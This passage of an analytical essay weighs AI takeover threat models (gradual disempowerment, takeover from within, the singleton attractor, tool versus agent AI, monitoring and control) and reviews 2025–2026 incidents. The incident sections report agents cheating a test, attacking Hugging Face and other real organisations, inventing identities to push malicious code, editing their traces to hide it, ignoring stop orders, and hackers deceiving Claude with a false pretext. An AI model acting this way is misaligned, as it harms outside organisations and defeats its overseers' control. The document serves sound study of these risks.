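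He also doubts that the same thing would happen everywhere. The European Union has traditionally protected workers and regulated markets, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. A worldwide loss of human influence would have to overcome all these systems. Christiano would reply that cautious countries fall behind, but a country can be poorer than its neighbours and still govern itself if they leave it alone.

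Jedlička suggests that people might react to advanced AI before it exists. He calls this a "social singularity", a sudden change in society caused by the expectation of a technological breakthrough. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. A prediction that AI will disempower people could instead keep that from happening, if enough people believed it and forced governments to act.

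Kulveit and colleagues anticipated the objection that people would notice and stop the process. They replied that companies, governments and individuals who refused to replace people with AI would lose out to those who went ahead, and that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the politics and culture that might otherwise restrain them. Christiano expected popular movements for reform, but thought they would be poorly directed because few people would understand what had gone wrong. So none of them assumed that people would be completely passive, though they wrote much less about resistance than Jedlička would like.

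The historical examples fit these replies better than Jedlička suggests. He acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. Factory workers later won better conditions largely through unions and the vote, when employers could not run their factories without them. The studios also needed writers in 2023. These cases show that people can resist new technology while employers still need their work, but they are much weaker evidence of what people could do afterwards. The outcome may therefore depend on whether people react before they lose their bargaining power. AI is already affecting well-organised professions, which is some reason to expect an early reaction.

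Unlike workers, owners would keep their legal rights after their labour lost its value. If most citizens held shares in automated companies, directly or through a pension fund or the state, they would have an income and votes at shareholders' meetings. But they would still need courts and police to enforce those rights against the companies. They would also need directors who understood what the companies were doing, and in the production web the directors no longer understand this.

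Resistance might not improve the outcome either. Jedlička imagines a conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost theirs because of it. He accepts that gradual disempowerment could go on for a long time before people revolted, and that a government which crushed the revolt might settle the country's future permanently.

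## Whether people stay in charge of human-AI systems

A general who uses AI to seize a state rules it only while the AI follows his orders. If the AI stops obeying and he cannot regain control, he becomes one of its victims, and the case counts as one of autonomous AI. If this always happened, human-AI systems would be only a stage on the way to autonomous AI, and a coup would matter mainly because it gave an AI control of an army.

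In *Paths to failure*, O'Connell and colleagues expect this of any ruler, company or state that works with an AI which keeps improving.

### Takeover from within and the singleton attractor

Takeover from within happens inside a single human-AI system. At first, the general's AI summarises intelligence reports, and he compares the summaries with what his officers tell him. As the AI improves, he finds that he usually regrets overruling it, so he overrules it less often and dismisses officers whose advice he no longer uses. Eventually he can't judge the AI's proposals and simply signs them. O'Connell and colleagues think people may hand over decisions willingly, or because the AI forces or manipulates them. Either way, they become figureheads, and eventually the system can run without them. One commenter on the text adds that it would probably be easy to train a model to predict what the people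 in such a system do, so the system would be easy to destabilise.

Rivalry between systems then reduces their number. The singleton attractor hypothesis says that all AI systems will eventually converge on one utility function, a single ranking of possible outcomes that they all work towards. O'Connell and colleagues expect this however many AIs the world starts with, and however people and machines initially divide power. Companies or states with comparable AIs would fight over computing power. If each AI could improve itself, power would quickly shift to the side whose AI improved fastest, and the people on that side would already be figureheads.

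The argument needs four premises:

- The intelligence of AIs can grow without any practical limit, and it grows at different speeds.
- A stronger AI has nothing to gain from cooperating with weaker ones.
- People who rely on an AI for their decisions lose control of it.
- The AI has aims of its own, which differ from theirs.

The premises about growth and cooperation bear on how many powers survive but not on who runs them. A sole surviving power could be an AI that obeys a dictator, and a world with many AIs could have no people in charge of any of them. Human-AI systems turn into autonomous AI only if the premises about reliance and separate aims are true.

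### Would one AI outgrow the rest?

Suppose two AIs start with equal capability, and one doubles its capability every four months while the other takes five. After five years, the faster one has doubled 15 times and the slower one 12 times, so the faster one is eight times as capable. If both doubled every four months but one had started a month earlier, it would stay about 19% ahead. The hypothesis therefore needs a lasting difference in speed, which a rival could reduce by copying or stealing the leader's methods.

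The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely, but their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) questions how fast this will happen and how much power it will bring. They argue that hardware and money limit AI research, and that researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. They also argue that some tasks have an "irreducible error". Chance helps decide elections, for example, so beyond a certain point more intelligence won't improve election forecasts. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, rejects their arguments about speed in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

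O'Connell and colleagues argue that people cooperate because each has skills the other lacks, while a superintelligent AI could acquire any skill for itself. But a weaker party can be worth trading with even if it is worse at everything. For example, a strong AI might be able to do 100 scientific analyses or 100 repairs in a day, and a weak one only one analysis or 20 repairs. If the strong AI needs 20 repairs and makes them itself, it has time for 80 analyses. If it gives the weak AI ten analyses in exchange for the repairs, it can do 100 analyses and keep 90.

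The strong AI could gain even more by seizing the weak AI's computers and running copies of itself on them. Whether it trades or attacks depends on how much it would lose by attacking, and a rival with nuclear weapons or well-guarded data centres could make those losses very large. O'Connell and colleagues also consider a merger, in which an AI that wants paperclips and an AI that loves cats agree to make cat-shaped paperclips. They doubt such a bargain would last, because it requires a stable balance of power. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs do merge and people die anyway, so people could not count on being safe if this premise were false.

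O'Connell and colleagues also cite our own species as evidence, saying that it exterminated all other hominids and has largely ignored the needs of other life. This shows what a more intelligent species can do to weaker ones, but it is poor evidence for convergence on a single aim, since people have dominated the planet for thousands of years while living in separate states with different aims. O'Connell and colleagues could answer that people can't raise their own intelligence as an AI might.

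### Does relying on an AI mean losing control of it?

Most people who invest in a fund could not judge the manager's trades, but they still have some control because they can compare the fund's returns with the market and take their money out. Relying on someone becomes dangerous when you have no other source of information and nobody to replace them with. The general has put himself in that position by dismissing the officers who could have told him a briefing was wrong.

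Even then, the AI's goals matter. Two versions of the general's AI could both run the ministries and write all the orders, which he signs without reading. One aims to do what he wants, while the other aims to get computing power and finds his signature useful for that. For years, nobody could tell them apart. If the general then decided, against the AI's advice, to release his political prisoners, the obedient AI would warn him that this would weaken him, but would still open the prisons. The other would pretend to lose the order, or show him forged evidence of a plot.

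The general with the obedient AI no longer does any work, but he still rules, so his state remains a commanded human-AI system. The comment about predicting people's actions can be answered the same way. If a model predicted the general's orders perfectly and issued them for him, he would still be in charge as long as his orders overrode the model's when he changed his mind.

Takeover from within therefore requires an AI whose aims conflict with its owner's. O'Connell and colleagues assume this conflict from the start, by taking the AI to be misaligned by default, rather than deriving it from the owner's growing reliance on the AI. MIRI's claim that a dictator with superintelligence would not control it depends on a similar assumption. Anyone who expects alignment to succeed should expect many human-AI systems to last, with the same people in command.

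In an awkward intermediate case, the AI chooses everything the general reads. It may then gradually change what he wants, even if it only learned to give him briefings he would like. He would stop disagreeing with it and so never need to overrule it.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by two MIRI researchers, gives a reason to expect AIs to develop aims of their own. It argues that engineers can't simply choose to make an AI a docile tool, because training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and another OpenAI model that thought of a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA for it. Both models showed initiative in how they pursued a task, but o1 was still trying to complete the task it was assigned, which is quite different from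 having aims of its own.

### Why agents replace tools

One way to keep people in charge would be to build AI that only gives advice. Holden Karnofsky called this "tool AI" in 2011 and compared it to Google Maps, which scores routes and leaves the driver to choose one. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that such tools will lose out to agents, which carry out the actions themselves.

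Gwern's economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. Suppose an AI takes nine hours to design a machine part and an engineer takes one hour to check it. An AI a hundred times faster would finish the design in about five minutes, but the job would still take more than an hour, with over 90% of that time spent on the check. A competitor who skipped the check would finish an hour sooner. Similarly, if a human overseer causes half the delay in each decision at a high-frequency trading firm, the firm can at most double its speed while it keeps the overseer.

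People may also stop improving a human-AI system's results. In "advanced chess", human players compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Through the late 1990s and early 2000s, players began leaving most of the play to the programs and picked among the moves they suggested. According to Gwern, from around 2007 victories increasingly came from human errors, including mouse slips, that the opposing program could exploit. Players still contributed mainly by preparing openings.

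Gwern also thinks agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can decide which data to collect and which parts of a problem deserve more computation, while a tool has to work with what people give it. The Go program AlphaGo learned to play at a professional level by predicting the moves in human games, and became superhuman only after it played against itself. If acting would not help with a problem, an agent can just give advice, provided it has learned when to stop.

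*Tools want to become agents* makes a weaker argument that does not depend on competition. If someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses only resources its owner controls, those resources include the AI itself. The AI may be cleverer and faster than any of the owner's staff, so the best plan may well be to let it act. An owner who followed good advice could end up with an agent even if the AI never had the goal of becoming one.

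Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters could slow the move towards autonomous AI. He expected American drones to move gradually towards full autonomy, but according to Steckler, most still have human pilots. Even so, AI companies are now deliberately building agents because customers want them.

The argument is convincing about who will do the work, but less so about who will have authority. The owners of a trading firm can tell it to stop trading even though they don't approve individual trades. That power can fail in practice if harm happens faster than people can react. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose automated system lost money so quickly that its staff struggled to find the fault and intervene. The owners still had authority over the firm, but it did little to help them that day.

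### The case that people with AI keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Gwern that if a person has to approve everything an AI does, the person will usually become a rubber stamp or the business will lose to a less careful competitor. But they consider this an extreme form of oversight and list many others. Auditors can examine a system before and during its use. Circuit breakers can halt it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold, which suits cases like Knight Capital. Engineers can restrict its access to what a task requires and make its actions reversible.

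They also object to comparing an AI with an unaided person. In their view, people have always become more powerful through their tools, so an AI should be compared with people who have AI. They concede that in chess the human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but say this is because chess rewards speed, which matters in few real tasks. Where speed does matter, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast parts and people keep control of the whole.

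Narayanan and Kapoor therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters for takeover from within because an AI that could talk owners into giving up power would not need to force them. Narayanan and Kapoor discount experiments in which subjects lose little or nothing by being persuaded.

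They expect much of human work to become supervising AI and the difficult job of specifying what it should do, and they think the market will encourage this because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using. Whether it does depends partly on who pays for the mistakes. Suppose one task in a thousand goes wrong and costs $1 million, so errors cost an average of $1,000 per task. If the firm bears all the damage, a check that costs $200 and catches half the errors saves it $500, so a sensible firm pays for the check. If other people bear nine-tenths of the damage, the check saves the firm only $50, and the firm drops it unless the law makes it pay for the rest.

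In September 2026, after agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their developers' control, Narayanan and Kapoor revised some of their views in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They said they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking. They still think control can keep pace with capability, but now say this will happen only if companies and governments invest enough in control. They believe the incidents support their expectation that dangerous behaviour will become visible early, because the agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces.

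The AI Futures Project denies that control is enough without alignment. The two sides are partly discussing different systems. Audits and circuit breakers work well on an AI that makes mistakes, but much less well on one that knows where these safeguards are and plans around them. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people should prevent AI systems from gaining that much power. But they do not expect people to make every decision. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, describes an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee chief executives leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI. The post objects that this hardly sounds like normal technology. Such delegation also sounds like the early stages of the general's career. The executives would remain in charge only if they could still get their way when they disagreed with the AI.

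### Do people still improve the results?

The largest study of this question, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. It analysed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. Across 370 measured effects, the combination did better on average than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

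Whether people and AI did better together than the AI did alone depended on which was better at the task. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they managed only 69% because people wrongly overruled the AI. In another, people classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. People improved the results when they were better than the AI and could tell when to trust it. As AI improves, this condition will hold for fewer tasks, much as happened in chess. In all these experiments, though, researchers chose the task and decided what counted as a right answer, so the AI had no chance to gain authority over anyone.

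People might first become unnecessary in AI research, and this would matter most there because it could lead to the rapid self-improvement that O'Connell and colleagues assume. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its AI, Claude, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means that the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or collaborated in more than 90% of the work. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously, meaning that it identified a problem and then developed, tested and deployed a solution without anyone's involvement.

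OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also reported 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday, though people still decided what the agents should do. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work the company hands over, and does not mean that agents could replace three researchers.

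Both companies measured themselves, using different methods, so their figures can't show which relies more on AI. Anthropic built its index from Slack messages and other internal records. It acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says in *When AI Builds AI* that nearly all the evidence on this subject consists of patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

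Outsiders who have seen more still have trouble checking it. METR, which tests what AI models can do, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR wrote that from Anthropic's original evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. It accepted that conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests. According to Globaia, in a later assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

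These numbers measure who does the work. Anthropic's monitoring figures bear more directly on who is in charge. In August about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time, and a monitor checked every action before it took effect. The monitor blocked more than 20,000 decisions that month, about one in 47,000. Each week another system flagged around 100,000 records of agents' work for further automated review, and about 50 of them reached a person. The company's staff can presumably change the monitors or switch them off, so these figures do not show that they have lost control. But most of what they know about the agents comes through other automated systems.

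Even if people stay in control of AI, they could use it to harm others. The Decoder describes a scenario by Anthropic in which AI keeps making research more efficient but people still choose its direction. A company of 100 could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic believes it is on this path and warns that this path could lead to authoritarian surveillance and manipulation. The Decoder also reports that human code review had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, as Amdahl's law would predict. Each such bottleneck gives the company a reason to remove people from the process, including some who could have refused an improper order.

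### How to tell whether authority has passed to an AI

A company could test whether managers are still in charge of its AI by adding 20 deliberately bad proposals to every 1,000 they review. If managers reject 18 of them, they are still making decisions, but if they reject only one, their approval has become a formality. How often managers overrule the AI is harder to interpret. If they overruled 10% of its proposals last year and 1% this year, the AI may have improved or the managers may have stopped reading. The share of work that AI leads doesn't measure people's authority either, because they could keep all of it while AI led 100% of the work, or lose it while still doing much of the work themselves.

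| Test | People still have authority | Authority has weakened or passed |
|---|---|---|
| Mix bad proposals with real ones | Managers reject most of them | Managers approve nearly all of them |
| Order a change that the AI advised against | The change happens and lasts | The AI delays the change, reinterprets it or quietly undoes it |
| Compare the AI's reports with an independent source | People find the errors and can act on them | No independent source remains |
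| Run the organisation without the AI for a week | Work slows down but continues | Nobody dares to try |

A hospital could fail the last test without having an AI in charge. If the staff could no longer treat patients without an AI that obeyed every order, the hospital might be part of an uncommanded human-AI system. An AI that undid its owner's orders would be much stronger evidence of takeover from within.

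Whether people stay in charge also depends on who chooses the goals. Fortune (2026) reports that the automated researcher OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028 could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision, though OpenAI says it will work under human supervision. A system that chooses its own questions can still be under human control, just as a university can close the laboratory of a professor who chooses hers. Letting the system choose would be more serious if OpenAI's managers no longer understood the questions well enough to reject one, or if the system's results determined which goals they considered.

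An AI that wanted power could pass all of these tests by waiting, since it would lose little by obeying an order about a hospital rota or a marketing budget. The most informative orders threaten whatever the AI might be trying to achieve. One example is an order to replace it with a successor trained by other people using a different method. If the replacement kept hitting unexplained problems, the company would have reason to suspect that its managers were no longer in charge.

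## What real incidents show about each category

Since September 2025, AI systems have broken into real organisations, sometimes on human orders and sometimes without them. These incidents give some evidence about whether people or AI systems already have the means and the motive for a catastrophe. The main questions about each incident are who set the goal, who chose the steps, who could have stopped it, and how much harm it did.

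### Espionage and other misuse

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that hackers were using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. It named the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets and a handful of successful break-ins.

The hackers chose the targets. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of work, so the hackers claimed to work for legitimate security firms and to be testing defences. Claude then did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding and preparing a way in, and a human operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. People also decided when to use stolen passwords and which data to keep. They had to check Claude's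 results carefully because it often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up.

TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that outside experts thought Anthropic had probably exaggerated Claude's independence and played down the human role, and that some suspected the claim was marketing. If they are right, Claude was a less capable hacker than Anthropic said, but the campaign is an even clearer case of a commanded human-AI system. An operator who approves a break-in after ten minutes can have as much authority over it as one who works on it all night.

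Anthropic could end the campaign because the hackers depended on its service. It closed their accounts as it found them and warned the victims. Anthropic could not have cut off hackers who ran an openly available model on their own computers.

In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked people who tried to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance, and research that could have led to biological weapons, according to The Korea Times. These attempts show that some people already have the motives Nielsen and Forethought worry about. They are weaker evidence of what such people could achieve, because Anthropic stopped them.

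AI agents may also obey people who have no right to command them. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks testing six agents that had their own email accounts and computers, and often tried to mislead them. Some agents took orders from people who weren't their owners, and some disclosed sensitive information. But the agents rarely used the tools that would have let them act on their own initiative. Even when told to work autonomously, they usually asked a person for detailed instructions. Faulty scheduling software may partly explain this. Within five months, a different set of agents showed far more initiative.

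### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. It meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI allowed two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate for six days. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

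Each task required the agent to break into a program through one particular weakness, which was impossible in an estimated 30% to 40% of cases. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and came across others doing the same. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Within hours, they could produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the research paper about the test and concluded that an automatic grader would check how they got their answers. OpenAI used no such grader, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks.

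The agents hoped that private files at Hugging Face would help them deceive this imaginary grader. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the grader, and the grader was the main motive for about 60. Most also wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 wanted passwords or computer access more generally. Wijk and colleagues used another AI to classify these motives and did not have time to check its work in detail.

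The classification relies on the agents' written reasoning, which can be misleading. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, cites studies in which models gave plausible reasons that may have been unrelated to how they reached their answers. But the agents' behaviour also suggests that they were mainly focused on the test. One agent that had organised much of the cheating seems to have stopped focusing on Hugging Face after others found no connection between Hugging Face's computers and ExploitGym.

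Many agents wrote that the attack went beyond their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access on the grounds that this was manipulative. But more than 90% of the agents active on the message board during the attack joined in, and Wijk and colleagues found none that tried to alert a human. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test so that others could learn from the result, a degree of cooperation that human plotters can rarely expect from people they have just met.

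OpenAI had already interrupted this behaviour once. Agents were using an earlier message board in June, and their activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI replaced the system two days later, which erased the messages, and then restarted its tests. By the evening of 8 July, agents had created another board. The attack on Hugging Face began to fade on 12 July, when many agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside their control shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. By then, the agents had obtained private database records and code.

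The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) calls the attack an early example of AI that has "gone rogue". It also notes that the agents did not copy themselves out of OpenAI's systems. They were still running on computers that OpenAI could switch off.

### Other tests that reached real targets

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. Claude's task was to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional network. It was told it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner. Anthropic also ran the tests without the filters and monitoring it uses on public models.

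The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the company was real, but it did not stop for that reason. It obtained passwords and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code that ran on 15 real systems. It had noted early on that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
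- An internal research model broke into another company's application, worked out that the target was real, and stopped.

The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the attacks. Anthropic found no sign that a model was "pursuing a goal of its own", and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. That assessment fits Mythos 5 better than Opus 4.7. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7 continued because it thought the real company was part of the exercise, but describes such reasoning in only two of the four runs.

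On 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code publicly, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. But AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse result.

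AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters to measure the most the models could do. It had not told them to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions led an agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI doesn't think these mistakes explain all the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. It still does not know when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

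### Means and motives

| Incident | Who set the goal | Who chose the steps | Who could stop it | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Hackers | Mostly Claude, with human approval at important points | The hackers, or Anthropic by closing their accounts | A handful of break-ins and stolen data |
| Misuse that Anthropic reported in September 2026 | Users | Users, with Claude's help | Anthropic, which blocked them | None reported from the blocked attempts |
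| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | OpenAI set the test; agents decided to cheat | Agents | OpenAI and Hugging Face | A major break-in and exposure of private data |
| Anthropic's tests, from April 2026 | Anthropic and its partner | Claude | Anthropic and its partner, had they been watching | Break-ins at three organisations |
| AISI's tests, July 2026 | AISI | Agents | AISI, which ended the runs within an hour of the alert | None found; a maintainer rejected the malicious code |

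The same kind of skill appears in both categories. GTG-1002's hackers deliberately gave Claude false information that led it to treat attacks on real organisations as legitimate security work, and Anthropic's testers gave it similar information by mistake. People wanted the data stolen in the espionage campaign, but nobody wanted the break-ins that Claude carried out in the tests while trying to finish an exercise.

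The unsanctioned attacks therefore show that AI systems chose harmful means on their own, but not that the systems had a lasting aim of ruling anyone. The systems' goals came from tasks that people had set. Even the Hugging Face agents, which spent days on a project nobody had assigned, were trying to pass a test.

The attack does support one part of the case for autonomous AI. Carlsmith expects AIs with many different goals to seek access and resources, and agents with hundreds of different tasks did this. The attack is much better evidence than OpenAI's game of hide-and-seek, because these agents attacked real computers. But their interest in access lasted only as long as the test, and an AI with a more permanent goal would have a reason to keep whatever access it gained. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances.

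The people behind GTG-1002 clearly intended to harm their victims, but stealing secrets from a few organisations is very far from controlling the world. Governments spied on one another long before AI. None of the attacks, whether human-directed or unsanctioned, came near the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise or gave anyone control of an army, which Steckler considers the hardest part of a takeover.

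### Why the number of incidents cannot settle the question

The number of incidents in each category is not a reliable measure of its danger, because the totals depend heavily on who looks for incidents and who reports them. Anthropic discovered its break-ins, the earliest of which dated back to April, only after OpenAI's disclosure of an attack prompted it to search. Krueger (2026) points out in *Rogue AI is already here* that AI developers have no general duty to report such events or let outsiders investigate them. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says that two companies' disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern".

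Misuse is at least as hard to count. Anthropic can see what people do with Claude but not what they do with other companies' models. Governments that use AI to spy on their citizens have little reason to publish the details. A company may also gain from announcing an attack that makes its product look powerful, as some critics of the GTG-1002 report suspected.

Measured rates depend heavily on test conditions. Unsanctioned actions occurred in about 8% of AISI's runs, while break-ins occurred in about one in 23,500 of the runs Anthropic reviewed. The first rate is roughly 1,900 times the second, although both sets of tests included Mythos 5. AISI counted a wider range of actions, gave its agents open internet access, and used a challenge that was sometimes impossible as described. Neither rate applies to ordinary use, where companies normally keep their safeguards on.

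The models behind the AISI figure also differed widely. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 contained unsanctioned actions, compared with one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the other 44. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Some of the misbehaviour therefore spread from run to run, so the runs were not independent trials.

The total also depends on what counts as one incident. The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident or as 700 agents misbehaving. Malpedia's entry for *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) also lists Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026, which Malpedia tags with 37 designations of the same kind as GTG-1002, so it could count as one report or 37 cases. The Decoder says METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from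 test environments or faked results. A total like this gives an agent that lies about finishing a task the same weight as one that breaks into a company.

Incidents can also be hard to sort by cause. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, describes the Anthropic break-ins as a malfunction caused by misconfiguration. Krueger would presumably call them rogue AI. Both descriptions are reasonable, because people left the connection open and the AI chose what to attack.

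We could learn little about extreme incidents even from a perfect count of small ones. Suppose there are 1,000 cases of misuse a year and ten cases of agents acting on their own. If one misuse case in ten million led to an existential catastrophe, the yearly risk would be one in 10,000. If one autonomous case in 10,000 did, the risk would be one in 1,000. Autonomous AI would then be ten times as dangerous, despite causing only a hundredth as many incidents. With different assumptions, misuse could be the greater danger. Nobody can measure these proportions, because neither kind of catastrophe has been observed.

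Some of the worst outcomes might produce no incidents beforehand. A president could build a robot army loyal to himself through ordinary military purchases. A society could gradually stop serving people even if every company obeyed the law and every AI worked as intended. The record of 2025 and 2026 contains no clear case of an uncommanded system heading for catastrophe, but incident reports would be a poor way to find one.

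### Has rogue AI arrived?

In March 2026, four months before the Hugging Face attack, the AI researcher Krueger declared that rogue AI had arrived. Krueger, who founded a campaign group called Evitable, cited three events that occurred within three weeks. An AI agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code. Another agent deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta and ignored her repeated orders to stop until she shut it down. A Chinese agent reportedly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

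All three did limited damage. The cryptocurrency case comes closest to an AI pursuing money for itself, but Krueger says nobody knows why it happened. He argues that agents can now carry out the kind of threats that chatbots could only make, and that researchers have no reliable way to prevent this. The July attacks and a similar case that Meta disclosed in August fit his warning better than the events he cited, because the agents in the later incidents caused or attempted more serious harm.

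The mathematician Ann Dooms takes the opposite view in an article for VUB, a university in Brussels, arguing that the Hugging Face agents had no malicious intentions. OpenAI had trained them by rewarding successful actions, failed to detect the undesirable ones, and put them in an environment with security holes. In her view, stories about AI "civilisations" distract people from these blunders and even win OpenAI admiration. She thinks part of the real danger is the reckless race between developers.

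Both could be right about the same event, since MIRI never assumed malice in its argument. Dooms explains how training can reward undesirable behaviour much as people worried about autonomous AI would. They disagree mainly about whether better engineering can fix the problem. Krueger expects that no amount of investment will solve it in the foreseeable future, while Dooms points to better ways of rewarding and developing agents.

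Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls what happened in AISI's tests "genie behavior." The phrase fits most of the July incidents, in which someone asked for a result and the AI pursued it in ways that person would never have approved. This behavior could be dangerous in either category, since a general using an AI to take over a country might accept its methods as long as they worked.

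Krueger warns about how people use AI as well as about runaway machines. In September, he told the Los Angeles Times that people increasingly delegate decisions to AI, including whom to kill in a war, and that "we are handing over more and more power to it". That danger begins in human-AI systems, when people choose to give up control.

Future tests should help show how much of the problem is poor engineering. If most of it is, agents should stop attacking outsiders once developers give them solvable tasks, clear limits and properly sealed environments. AISI's results give some reason to doubt this, because agents attacked outsiders even in some runs where they could have solved the challenge as intended. But AISI had not told those agents to leave real people alone, so the runs did not test whether they would obey such an instruction.

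## Estimates of how likely and how bad each category is

Nobody can infer from incident records how likely either kind of catastrophe is, so any estimate relies on judgement. Comparing the two categories requires estimating both on the same terms, which few researchers have tried to do. Carlsmith, for example, estimated the risk from autonomous AI alone, and Hubinger's figure of more than 10% covers extinction from AI by any route.

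### A survey of specialists from 2020

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sought direct estimates by sending a survey to 135 researchers at organisations that work on AI safety and governance, including MIRI and Open Philanthropy. They received 75 replies and published the results in 2021, so the answers are now dated. Martin's report for the Center on Long-Term Risk draws on the same survey for its misuse scenarios, but dates it to 2019.

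Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked each researcher to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and to say how likely each of five scenarios was to have caused it. A sixth option covered everything else.

| Scenario | What happens | Category |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Autonomous AI |
| Part 2 of *What failure looks like* | Several AIs that training has accidentally taught to seek influence end human influence for good | Autonomous AI |
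| Part 1 of *What failure looks like* | AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some influence over the future | Disputed |
| War | People fight a war that would not have happened, or not have been so destructive, without AI | Human-AI system |
| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war | Human-AI system |

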